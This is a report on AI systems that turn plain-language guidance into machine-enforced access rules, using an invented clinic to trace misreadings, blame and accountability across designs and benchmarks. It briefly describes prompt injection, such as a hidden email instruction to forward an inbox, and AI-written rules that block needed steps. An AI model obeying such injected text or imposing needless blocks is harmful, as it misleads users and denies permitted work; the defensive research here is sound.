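# AI intermediaries that turn human guidance into machine rules: who answers when the guidance is misread

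## What an AI intermediary does, and what it means to answer for it

An AI intermediary, which some writers call a proxy, is an AI system that turns a person's guidance into rules that other software follows. The guidance is what the person says they want, in ordinary language. An office manager might use an intermediary to decide which staff can open which files, and a traveller might use one to limit what a booking program can buy. The guidance usually leaves details open, and the intermediary fills them in. The other software works only from the finished rules.

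People were translating written guidance into machine rules before AI began doing it. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a manual for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) distinguish a "natural language policy", which people can read, from a "digital policy", which compiles directly into something a machine can execute. They warn that natural language policies may be ambiguous and so hard to encode. They describe rules written by an administrator or the owner of the files, but large language models now do some of that writing. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, explain that this is appealing because business staff state access requirements as sentences, while the formal languages that enforce them take specialist skill.

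Ordinary instructions leave out a great deal. "Handle my travel", an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), does not specify a spending limit, which airports are acceptable, or who may see the traveller's identity documents. Software that enforces limits needs these details, and when a language model fills them in, the software enforces the model's guesses as rules.

### The chain and the people along it

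A person gives guidance. The AI intermediary chooses one interpretation of it and writes that down as a machine-executable policy ("rule" for short), which is precise enough for software to apply without further interpretation. An enforcement point, the software between a user and whatever the rules protect, then checks each requested action and allows or blocks it. The outcome is the effect on people, such as whether someone can open a file.

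*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for AI agents. It divides the technical part of this path into specifying, deriving and enforcing a policy. The AI intermediary derives the policy. In some systems, the user states a policy and AI compiles it into a rule. In others, AI predicts the rule from context, such as the task the user has just requested, and the user states no policy. This difference affects who is to blame, because nobody can fairly fault users for how they worded a policy they never stated.

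A rule can also go wrong after the intermediary has written it correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats capturing what the user permits and enforcing it as separate obligations. In its example, a user allows an assistant to send a particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. Every component does its own job, including the mail service, which checks the credential properly but would deliver anything to anyone.

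Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as set inclusion. If P is the approved policy and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, then every effect that M(P) allows must also be allowed by P. The condition takes P as given, so a system can satisfy it even when P misstates what the user wanted.

These are the parties who may have to answer when that happens:

- The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the intermediary acts.
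- The approver is the person who confirms the rule before it takes effect. Some chains have no approver, and in others the principal does the approving.
- The deployer is the organisation that puts the intermediary to use.
- The provider is the company that makes the intermediary or the model inside it.
- The affected person bears the outcome, often without having had any part in the chain.

### Two failures at a clinic

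Imagine a clinic whose manager types, "Nurses can see the records of patients they are looking after, and only doctors may change prescriptions." An AI intermediary drafts the rules, an administrator in the clinic's IT office approves them, and the records system enforces them. The manager is the principal, speaking for the clinic. The clinic is the deployer, a software company is the provider, and the patients are the people affected.

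In failure A, the intermediary drops the condition "they are looking after", so every nurse can read every record. The rule may look right at a glance because the part about prescriptions is intact. It is a mistranslation, since no fair reading of the manager's sentence supports it. It is also over-permissive, meaning that it allows more than the guidance did.

The clinic is invented, but the error is familiar. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list recurring faults in rules that language models write directly. One is turning "the assigned nurse" into a check for the role of nurse, which every nurse passes. Another is dropping qualifiers such as "when assigned" without warning. Checking the syntax or compiling the code reveals neither fault.

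In failure B, the intermediary keeps the condition but interprets "looking after" as "formally assigned". A nurse covering a colleague's shift is not formally assigned to the colleague's patients, so the system locks her out of a record and a patient misses a dose. "Formally assigned" is a permitted reading because the manager's words allow it, even though she did not intend it.

A rule is a permitted reading of the guidance if a sensible colleague could defend it after comparing the two, and a mistranslation if not. Nobody could defend the rule in failure A, but the rule in failure B has a decent defence. Access control of the kind Hu and colleagues describe works on attributes, which are recorded facts about a user or a file, such as role or department. "Looking after" therefore has to become an attribute that the clinic's system holds, and formal assignment may be the only candidate. The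 judgement also depends on context, and reading "looking after" as formal assignment would be much harder to defend if the intermediary also had the shift rota with cover marked on it.

The two failures also err in opposite directions. Zhou and Zhang observe that an implementation which blocks some permitted operations still preserves the policy's restrictions, though it prevents some useful work. That is a reasonable way to think about leaks, but at the clinic the useful work is providing a patient's medicine. If safety were measured only by counting over-permissive rules, failure B would be recorded as a success.

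### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Causing a harm means making a difference to whether it happens, and that connection can be very slight. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, repeat an example from Dubnick, a scholar of public administration, in which a bus passenger leaves a seat empty and two people who meet there later marry. The passenger may be responsible for the marriage, yet nobody calls the passenger to account for it. The manager's choice of words helped cause the missed dose, but that does not settle whether she did anything wrong.

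Blame is a moral judgement about someone. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) hold that blame requires warrant, and they distinguish it from anger and from the judgement that an act was wrong. A patient may be angry that a stranger has read their file, and be right that something wrong took place, but still lack grounds for blaming the administrator.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The clinic's manager might answer to the board, and the clinic to a regulator. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, since without it the actor is only volunteering information.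 He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because open records do not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise them, so a clinic could publish every access log without yet having accounted to anyone.

Other writers use "accountability" more loosely. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Here, accountability means the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for that decision.

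Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, hold that a party is accountable for breaking a norm only if it is responsible for the breach. They are writing about personal relationships, and set aside legal liability and the accountability of developers. Their view is hard to apply to organisations because of what Cranefield and Oren, following earlier literature, call the problem of many hands: when a group acts, it can be difficult or impossible to determine who was responsible for a failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability beforehand. It can then attach to system owners, approval authorities or other allocated roles, and an investigation need not find one decisive actor. This suits the clinic better, because a patient needs someone to ask on the day of the failure, before anyone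 has worked out whose fault it was.

The intermediary itself can help give an account. Cranefield and Oren imagine an earthquake relief operation in which a human operator questions a delivery robot about late supplies. The robot reports that its rules let it request a new aerial map only if its current one was at least a day old, and the operator changes the rule. The exchange includes questioning, an explanation and a remedy, but anyone who wanted compensation or a penalty would have to turn to a person or an organisation.

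Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. It depends on local law and does not always coincide with blame. A clinic may owe a patient money even if no individual there behaved badly, and a person can behave badly without owing anything.

### When blame lands in the wrong place

Blame is misallocated when it is out of proportion to a party's causal part in the harm, its duty and its ability to prevent what happened. A party can receive too much blame or too little. Three questions test for it:

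1. Did the party contribute to the harm?
2. Did it have a duty to prevent the harm?
3. Could it have foreseen and prevented the harm?

The questions about duty and prevention follow a model of ordinary moral thinking from Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012). In this model, people who believe that someone caused harm unintentionally ask whether that person should have prevented it, and then whether the person could have. Foresight concerns what a party knew or could have known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* covers the philosophical discussion of this subject.

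People do not always blame in this way. Mandel (2009), in *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm*, tested whether causality, controllability and foreseeability predicted the blame that observers assigned. Only the observers' ratings of causal impact predicted it. A single case of negligence cannot establish a general habit, but it is a reason to use the three questions as a standard for judging blame rather than as a description of how people assign it.

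In failure A, the manager stated the condition clearly, so it would be wrong to blame her for its loss unless checking the rule was also her job. The administrator did have a duty to check it, since that is the purpose of approval. Whether he could have caught the error depends on what he saw. If the screen showed him code and a notice that it had compiled, he had little chance of noticing that a line was missing. The clinic could have found the error with one test, by logging in as a nurse and requesting the record of a patient on another ward. Hu and colleagues say that policies need thorough testing before enforcement. The provider built or chose a model known to drop conditions, and if it sold the product for this purpose, it is hard to see how it could avoid responsibility under any of the three questions. A nurse who used the open access to read a neighbour's file would also deserve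 blame, but that would not reduce anyone else's.

Responsibility for Failure B is harder to assign. The manager's wording was ambiguous, and she knows that nurses cover for one another, but she had little reason to expect the intermediary to turn "looking after" into a database field. The provider knew nothing of this clinic's shifts, but it could have known that such phrases have several meanings and built the product to ask which one was meant. The clinic could have kept an emergency override. Testing would have helped only if the tester had thought of cover shifts, because tests derived from the intermediary's own reading would all pass. Each party contributed to the failure, and each can plausibly say it did not foresee it. Blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the failure, perhaps the nurse at the bedside or the administrator who clicked "approve", a pattern that Madeleine Elish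 named the moral crumple zone. Or it may fall on nobody, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence settles all three questions, and some kinds bear on none of them directly.

- Design documents describe where in the chain the AI interprets, and what a person gets to see before a rule takes effect. That helps to establish who could have prevented an error. They are weaker on commercial products: Michael and Roesner tried out five commercial agents and could not examine how any of them represents its rules internally, because all five are closed-source.
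- Benchmark tests measure how often a generated rule departs from a reference answer. They inform judgements of what a provider or deployer should have foreseen. They are better at finding failures like A, because an answer key that fixes one meaning in advance hides the ambiguity behind failure B.
- Incident reports record whom companies, investigators and the press blamed after real failures. Only failures that came to light produce reports, so they give no failure rate.
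- Experiments find out whom people blame when a researcher changes one feature of a story at a time. They cannot tell us whether the blame is deserved.
- Philosophical arguments address desert, including whether an AI system can have duties at all.
- Legal sources state who must pay or bear a penalty in a given jurisdiction. A court's answer may rest on a contract or a statute that has little to do with who was at fault.
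- Studies of records and audits ask whether anyone can reconstruct the chain afterwards. Hu and colleagues note that systems which decide by attributes can lose accountability if nobody ties each access to a specific user. At the clinic a useful record would also have to connect that access to the rule, the rule to the administrator's approval, and the approval to the manager's sentence.
- Studies of escalation, in which the intermediary stops and refers a decision to a person, test whether asking would have prevented the harm. The question "Does 'looking after' include nurses covering a shift?" would have taken the manager a few seconds to answer, provided that the system could tell it needed asking.

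## Design documents: how guidance becomes an enforced rule

Every AI intermediary has to interpret the guidance at some point, and existing designs differ mainly in when that happens. The timing matters for blame, because it determines whether anyone gets a chance to notice a misreading before it takes effect. There are three main designs:

- Translating once: a language model turns the guidance into formal rules, and ordinary software enforces them until somebody changes them.
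- Translating for each task: a language model writes new rules whenever the user asks for something, and ordinary software enforces them until the task is over.
- Judging each action: the guidance stays in prose, and a language model consults it every time a person or program tries to do something.

### Translating the guidance once

A clinic that uses the first design needs the language model only while it writes the rules. After that, the enforcement point is conventional software, which always gives the same answer to the same request. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe a system of this kind. It writes rules in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program for enforcing access rules. The system would process the clinic manager's sentence like this:

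1. Split the text. The model decides whether the text contains an access rule at all, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for, and breaks compound sentences apart. The manager's sentence becomes one statement about records and another about prescriptions.
2. Extract the parts. For each statement, the model records a decision, a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and a purpose. The first statement yields "allow", "nurse", "view", "patient record" and "patients they are looking after", with no purpose.
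3. Match the parts to the organisation's data. The system compares them with a schema, which lists the terms and data fields that the clinic's software recognises. If it cannot identify a subject, an action or a resource, it stops and tells the administrator what is missing.
4. Generate the code. The model writes a rule that uses only fields from the schema and blocks everything it does not explicitly allow.
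5. Check the code. A compiler and a style checker return errors to the model, for up to three rounds. Two fixed checks search the original sentence for phrases about ownership ("their own records") or status ("pending") and return the rule if it has no matching condition. The system also generates test requests, some that the rule should allow and some that it should refuse, and runs them.
6. Enforce the rule. Open Policy Agent evaluates each request against it.

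Failure A, in which every nurse can read every record, can begin at step 2 or step 4 if the model drops the condition. The process does not halt at step 3 when a condition is missing, presumably because many sound rules have no condition. Failure B, in which the system locks out a nurse covering a shift, comes from step 3, where "looking after" has to match a field the clinic already has.

Step 5 would probably catch neither. The fixed checks cover phrases about ownership or status, so they would miss "looking after." The system builds the test requests from the parts extracted in step 2, then adjusts them to fit the conditions in the finished rule. If the condition was lost in step 2, the tests would lack it too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge this risk of correlated errors and plan to separate test writing from rule writing.

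### The clinic rule in code

A correct Rego version of the manager's sentence might look like this. Each `allow` block grants access only if every line inside it is true.

```rego
package clinic

# Block everything that no rule below allows.
default allow := false

# Nurses can see the records of patients they are looking after.
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "view"
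    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
    input.subject.id in input.resource.current_nurses  # assigned or covering
}

# Only doctors may change prescriptions.
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "doctor"
    input.action == "change"
    input.resource.type == "prescription"
}
```

The two failures differ from it by one line each:

```diff
# Failure A: without this line, any nurse can view any record.
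-    input.subject.id in input.resource.current_nurses

# Failure B: only the formally assigned nurse can view the record.
-    input.subject.id in input.resource.current_nurses
+    input.subject.id == input.resource.assigned_nurse
```

An administrator who reviews failure A sees three true and relevant lines and has to notice that a fourth is missing. Failure B has a fourth line, which looks like the condition the manager asked for. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because they expect non-technical staff to be able to read and check it. They do not report testing this with such staff, and someone who can read a rule may still miss what it lacks.

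The word "only" has also nearly disappeared from the rules. Nothing in the prescription block excludes anyone, and nurses are blocked only because no rule lets them change prescriptions. If a colleague later adds a rule that lets pharmacists do so, the manager's restriction ends even though no one deleted it. An explicit prohibition would be safer, but Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy found that language models often omit one even when the guidance plainly forbids something, and write only the line that blocks everything by default.

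In one variant, the model doesn't write the code. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the model fills in a template and a compiler with fixed rules builds the policy from it. The system also translates the policy back into English for comparison with the original text. The template prevents some coding errors and puts the model's interpretation in one place, where a reviewer could look for an empty condition.

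A record of the intermediate steps also helps after something goes wrong. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, an earlier account of their system, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) attach the extracted parts to each finished rule as an annotation. If the clinic's rule carried the annotation "condition: none", an investigator could compare it with the manager's sentence and see that the intermediary lost the condition during extraction. The administrator could have made the same comparison before approving the rule.

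### A commercial example: Amazon's AgentCore Policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product built on the first design. The product, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, runs AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to use. Its rule-making component left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the rules. Once an administrator connects a set of rules to the gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

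AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how an administrator states in English what the agent may do and a language model drafts rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source rule language. The draft then goes through two checks. The first builds a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and confirms that the rules mention only tools and inputs that exist. The second turns each rule into a mathematical formula and uses automated reasoning to look for logical faults. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists these faults as overly permissive rules, overly restrictive rules, and conditions that can never be met.

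In one of AWS's examples, a customer must be in both the gold tier and the platinum tier to get a refund, so the rule can never apply. In another, a discount is available if an order contains at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so everyone qualifies. The analysis also checks rules in combination. In one pair, the first rule allows gold customers refunds under $100, while the second forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. Prohibitions always override permissions in Cedar, so the first rule has no effect. If an administrator tries to connect this pair to the gateway, the operation fails with an explanation.

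The same software can compare an old version of a rule with a new one. AWS gives the example of a discount that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, which the old rule denied, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. People make such mistakes easily, and the software can find them without testing every order size.

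These checks would probably miss both clinic failures. Under failure A, receptionists still cannot open records, so the rule does not allow everything. Under failure B, assigned nurses can open them, so the rule does not block everything. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, which advises people writing guidance, gives "Allow users to view patient records" as a good instruction, in contrast to the vaguer "Allow users to access data". The example is meant to show how to name an action precisely, but taken literally it is broader than failure A, because it covers all users rather than all nurses.

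An organisation can also test rules before enforcing them. Besides an enforcing mode, AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a log-only mode for this purpose, in which the gateway records its decisions without blocking anything. At the clinic, a week of logging would probably expose failure B, because the log would contain refusals for nurses who were plainly doing their jobs. Failure A would be much harder to find, because the log would show nurses opening records with permission, and perhaps nobody would open a neighbour's file that week.

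### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Cedar evaluates each request separately. AWS has since released Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can also refer to what an agent did earlier, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account it has looked up within the past hour. AWS warns that because the history covers only one session, a limit on the number of transfers won't stop a determined caller, who can start another session.

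AgentCore Policy can also translate English into Dogwood, and AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is unusually open about the guesses involved. In one example, an imaginary bank blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The English wording doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. The translation counts every attempt, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. Like the clinic's "formally assigned", this is a permitted reading. But a customer whose transfers keep failing could reach the limit without moving any money, and the bank's compliance officer might have wanted that or never thought about it.

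Before translation, AWS filters out guidance that Dogwood cannot express, because a forced translation could pass validation and enforce the wrong thing. For example, an instruction to always act in the customer's best financial interest doesn't specify an action to permit or forbid, and a rule that depends on bank holidays won't work because Dogwood has no calendar of them. The translator returns the remaining rules beside the sentences they came from. AWS tells its customers to compare the two, because validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

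### What formal analysis can and cannot prove

Better mathematics would not remove the need for that comparison. Formal analysis treats a rule as the set of requests it allows. Software can prove that the clinic's rule allows no requests, that it allows every request the schema can describe, or that it allows only requests that another rule also allows. The proof covers every request the schema can describe, whereas a test covers only the requests somebody thought to try. If the claim is false, the software can usually produce a request that disproves it.

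Let I be the set of requests that the manager wanted to allow. The clinic needs P to equal I. But only part of I is in the manager's sentence. Another part is in her head, and she may not have decided the rest. Somebody has to write a formal version, I′, before the software can compare it with P. The software can then prove that P equals I′, but it can't check whether I′ equals I, which is the question the clinic began with.

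This does not make the proofs worthless. It moves the human effort to the writing of I′, and Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, built a system around that idea. Before a model writes the rule, the system sets two bounds for each type of request. The floor L contains the requests that the rule must allow, and the ceiling U contains all the requests that it may allow. The finished rule has to satisfy

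L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

Anything between the two bounds is optional. If the guidance lists every way to get access, the system makes L equal to U and leaves no room for discretion.

For the clinic, suppose the ceiling includes only nurses who are assigned to a patient or covering for someone who is. Failure A then exceeds the ceiling, and the software can return an example, such as a nurse from another ward opening the patient's record. Failure B falls below the floor if the floor includes nurses on cover, but passes if it includes only assigned nurses. The result therefore depends on somebody deciding how to treat cover shifts, which the manager's sentence did not specify.

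The system builds these bounds from small pieces, and a reviewer approves each one. For conditions, the reviewer sees a plain-English version next to the source sentence, which is much easier to check than a page of code. However, the reviewer can be a language model instead of a person, in which case one model would be approving another's interpretation. Vatsa and colleagues state that the finished rule matches the organisation's intent only as far as the approved bounds do.

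They also give an example of an error that nothing later in the process can detect. A musician lets members of her band download an album. If the schema stores "band member" as a role, members of any band can download it. In the system's actual run, the model proposed linking each album to a band and each band to its own members, which gives the right result. Similarly, if the clinic's schema contains job titles but no link between nurses and patients, any rule about nurses must cover all of them. AutoCedar can propose a missing field for the reviewer to approve, but adding the field does not put the shift rota into the clinic's records system.

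Ordinary quantities cause the same trouble. AWS's imaginary bank caps refunds at $2,500, and the translated rule compares the refund amount with the number 2500. If the refund software counts in cents, the rule caps refunds at $25. It would still be consistent and satisfiable, and would refer only to fields that exist.

Another response is to ask a second model to judge the meaning. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use one model to write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions and policy documents. Conventional software checks the form of the rules, and another model judges whether they reflect the original text. The second model may well catch a dropped condition, but its judgment is only an opinion, and it can misread the text in the same way as the first.

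Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs of an AI agent that works with medical records. In one set of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. They take the high block rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the written policy than an earlier hand-coded set did. However, they did not measure whether the agent could still do useful work, so the block rate does not show whether the rules are sound safeguards or too strict. They also warn that developers tend to switch off protections entirely when the rules are too narrow.

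### Writing new rules for each task

Permanent rules suit a clinic where nurses do much the same things every day. They work less well for a general assistant, because deleting email may be the purpose of one request and a harmful mistake in another. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca, a system that writes a separate set of rules for every request. A language model uses the request, descriptions of the available tools and some background information to write conditions for each tool, with a reason in plain English. Ordinary software then checks the agent's actions against those conditions.

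In one example, a user named Alice asks the assistant to find unread work email and answer anything urgent. Conseca's rules forbid deleting email and allow sending it only from Alice, to an address containing "@work.com", with the word "urgent" in the subject line. Requiring that word is a guess about how to recognise an urgent message. Someone who writes "The server is down" may need an immediate answer, but the rules would block a reply under that subject.

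The reason attached to the rule does not quite match it either. The stated reason is that the recipient must be one of the users on the work email list, but the pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com". A user who read only the reasons before approving the rules would have approved something narrower than what the software enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, or perhaps automated checks, to make sure that each reason matches its rule.

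Conseca interprets guidance after the user makes a request and before the agent acts. The developer can ask the user to approve the rules at that point, but does not have to. The system can log the rules, and the reasons for them, for later audit. The model that writes the rules sees only information that the developer trusts, to protect it from prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). In the prototype, this information included email addresses and folder names but not the contents of messages. The model therefore has little information to base its rules on when a user asks the assistant to carry out the tasks in a manager's email.

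In a small trial, the assistant completed an average of 12 of 20 tasks with Conseca and 14 without any rules. Some of the difference came from rules that blocked steps a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the design assumes the rule-writing model is safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian concede a version of this, saying that the rules can be no better than the model's grasp of the user's preferences, social norms and the work to be done.

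*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change while the agent works. In its example, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's to-do email requests. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email calls for reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing those tools. Later, the agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

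A logic program compares each proposed set of rules with the previous one. The change takes effect automatically unless it permits an action that the previous rules did not, in which case it needs approval. The attacker's instruction might lead the model to propose permission to send email, but that permission cannot take effect without approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

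Accountability depends largely on who gives that approval. The deployer can send requests to a person, refuse them all automatically or accept them all automatically. With automatic acceptance, the log would contain approvals that no person gave. The logic program compares each set of rules with the one before it, so it has nothing to compare the first set with. If the model misreads the user's original request and starts with permissions that are too broad, later changes can keep them in place without triggering a request for approval.

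Writing rules for each task also creates more interpretations of the guidance. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy note that their system can produce different rules from the same guidance when it runs twice. Under the first design, the clinic can pick one result, test it and keep it. Under the second, a nurse covering a shift might get access on Monday and lose it on Tuesday, although neither the guidance nor her duties have changed. An administrator cannot review every set of rules in advance. To explain Tuesday's refusal, the clinic would need a copy of the rules that applied to that task.

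### Judging each action against prose

The third design has no translated rule. The clinic would give a language model the manager's sentence, the nurse's request and relevant facts such as the shift rota, and the model would decide whether to allow access. It would interpret the sentence at the enforcement point, once for every request.

This could work well for the nurse in failure B, since finding her listed on the rota as cover would give the model good reason to let her in. The design can also apply guidance that AWS's translator has to set aside, such as an instruction to act in the customer's best interest. A mistake may affect only one request, instead of recurring until someone changes a bad rule.

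The drawback is that nobody can inspect the interpretation beforehand, because it does not exist until the request arrives. The administrator can read the guidance and try some sample requests, but similar requests may get different answers later. Mondl and colleagues criticise two common, similar designs, safety instructions in an agent's prompt and models trained to classify harmful content, because neither gives a formal guarantee. AWS adds that prompt injection can bypass controls inside the language model. The weakness is real, although both sources are promoting an alternative. At the clinic, a nurse could type "covering for Sam tonight" into the request, and a model without access to the rota might treat the claim as true.

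The trace consists of the request, the model's decision and any explanation the system saves. The model generates this explanation, which may not describe what produced the decision. There is no faulty line to correct, so the clinic would have to reword the guidance, supply more facts or change the model. There is also no approver who saw the mistake and let it through. The clinic and the provider would face most of the questions about prevention, the clinic for choosing this arrangement and the provider for what it claimed the model could do.

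Some systems combine a fixed rule with a model's judgement. AWS's imaginary bank wants to reject any dispute form that contains a US Social Security number. The Dogwood rule sends the text to a separate detection service, which returns a confidence score, and blocks the form if the score is at least 0.2. The person who wrote the guidance didn't mention a score, so the translator used the service's default, and that number now determines which customers can file a dispute.

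## Benchmark tests: how often the translation is wrong

In published tests, the share of correct translations ranges from 15% to more than 95%. Some of that range reflects differences in how good the systems are, but much of it comes from what the researchers counted as correct and how they treated guidance that produced no rule.

### The Apple study

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, tested their staged system, which breaks guidance into parts before it writes rules in Rego. They began with ACRE, a public collection of 485 access-control statements, and kept the 372 in which annotators had identified who acts, what they do and what they do it to. As a baseline, they used a single prompt to ask the same language model to turn each statement into Rego code that blocks by default and preserves the original meaning. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker,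 allowed a test request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

| | Single prompt | Staged system |
|---|---|---|
| Statements it tried to translate | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Correct, out of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct, out of the 77 that both translated | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Prohibitions with an active rule against the action | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership conditions present ("their own records") | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
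| Status conditions present ("pending") | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the failures are missing rules. The staged system produced about 187 correct policies and 19 faulty ones. It rejected the other 166 statements because it could not identify a clear subject, action or resource, although the annotators had found all three in every statement. The administrator learns about a rejected statement before anything goes live, and the 19 faulty policies had failed a check. Any policies that passed but were still wrong are more worrying, and the study does not report how many there were.

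The last three rows of the table rest on very few cases. A system that handled ownership conditions correctly only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. The two perfect scores are also for the two kinds of condition for which the system has a fixed check. The score records only that a condition is present, and that condition may be the wrong one, as in failure B, where the rule checks formal assignment and locks out a nurse on cover.

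Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe four ways in which rules written directly by a language model go wrong without any compiler noticing:

- The guidance forbids something, and the model writes only the line that blocks everything by default.
- The model drops a condition such as "for their team" or "when assigned". This is failure A, in which every nurse can read every record.
- The model replaces a particular person with a role, so that "the assigned nurse" becomes any nurse. At the clinic the effect would be the same as in failure A.
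- The model leaves out the default line. A request that matches no rule then gets the answer "undefined" instead of "no", and some enforcement points may let it through.

All four tend towards too much access. None of them describes failure B, which allows too little.

### What a passing test proves

Failure A could count as correct in this study, because a condition lost during extraction is also missing from the tests. The system would test the rule with a nurse opening a patient's record, which the rule allows, and perhaps with a receptionist doing the same, which it blocks. The code compiles and both answers match the expected results. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure shows that a policy works in operation, not that it fully matches what its author meant.

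In their earlier paper, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran two sets of tests on the same 371 compiled policies. When a language model wrote the tests, 82.2% of the policies allowed the request they should have allowed, compared with 62.1% when a fixed procedure wrote them. They attribute most of the failures to the tests rather than the rules. That is plausible, but it would mean the pass rate partly measures how well the tests were written. The paper also reports that 95.3% of policies compiled, which is 371 of the 389 statements the system accepted. The rate falls to 76% when all 485 statements it received are counted.

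One remedy is to have a different model write the tests. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 228 public software projects. Their system infers who should have access from each project's code, comments and documentation, because it has no single statement of guidance to work from. One model writes the rules, and a model from another company reads the same material and writes test requests with expected answers.

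After automatic repairs, between 99% and 100% of the rules passed their language's validity checks. Agreement with the expected answers was much lower, at 76% to 80% for Rego and 82% to 87% for Cedar. Agreement was above 98% for a third language, OpenFGA, but most OpenFGA requests depended on one condition or none, while more than a third of the Rego and Cedar requests depended on six or more.

Some of the disagreements are mistakes in the tests. Two annotators reviewed 390 tests and judged 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language. The comparison may also miss some errors because, as Mostofa and colleagues warn, both models read the same material and could misread it in the same way. Even so, the gap of roughly 20 points between the rates of valid Rego and agreed decisions is good evidence that successful compilation is a poor indicator that the code has the right meaning.

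In these projects, 41% to 56% of the developers' own policies failed the validity checks, so human rule writers are not a perfect standard either. A failed check doesn't always mean that a policy granted the wrong access, because in one project the rules were fine and a missing configuration file caused the failure.

### Comparing each rule with its sentence

The most direct way to score a translation is to have someone compare the rule with the guidance. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* reports such a test of its system, NGAC-IR, which translates sentences into an access-control model from NIST, the US standards institute. The test used 714 sentences from requirements documents for a health-record system, a university course-registration system and a conference-management system. The researchers, with help from a language model, scored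 each output against its sentence without knowing which system had produced it.

They judged 95.7% of NGAC-IR's outputs faithful, meaning that the rules match the sentence's meaning apart from minor problems. The figure was 89.5% when the same language model wrote the rules directly instead of filling in NGAC-IR's template, and 83.9% for an older published method using that model.

The success rate depends on what counts as correct, and the study scores the same outputs in three ways. Exactly matching the reference answer, which 44.5% did, is too strict a standard, since it fails a rule for writing "appointment_detail" where the annotator wrote "appointment_details". The share with no problems of any kind was 77.0%. Another 133 sentences had only minor problems, such as a name that is too general, and counting them as correct raises the figure to 95.7%.

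In access control, a name that is too general can widen access. In one example from the study, a sentence lets patients view their upcoming appointments, but the reference answer names the resource only as "appointment". A system that enforced that answer would show past appointments too. The researchers found 18 such reference answers. The share of safe translations is between 77% and 96%, depending on how many of the 133 minor problems widen access.

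### When the software ignores the condition

The researchers loaded NGAC-IR's rules into the Policy Machine, NIST's own software for its model. The Policy Machine cannot check conditions, so the ordinary export kept each condition as a comment and granted the permission at all times. For example, if students may register only until registration closes, the exported rule lets them register all year. For 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%), the export gave more access than the guidance stated.

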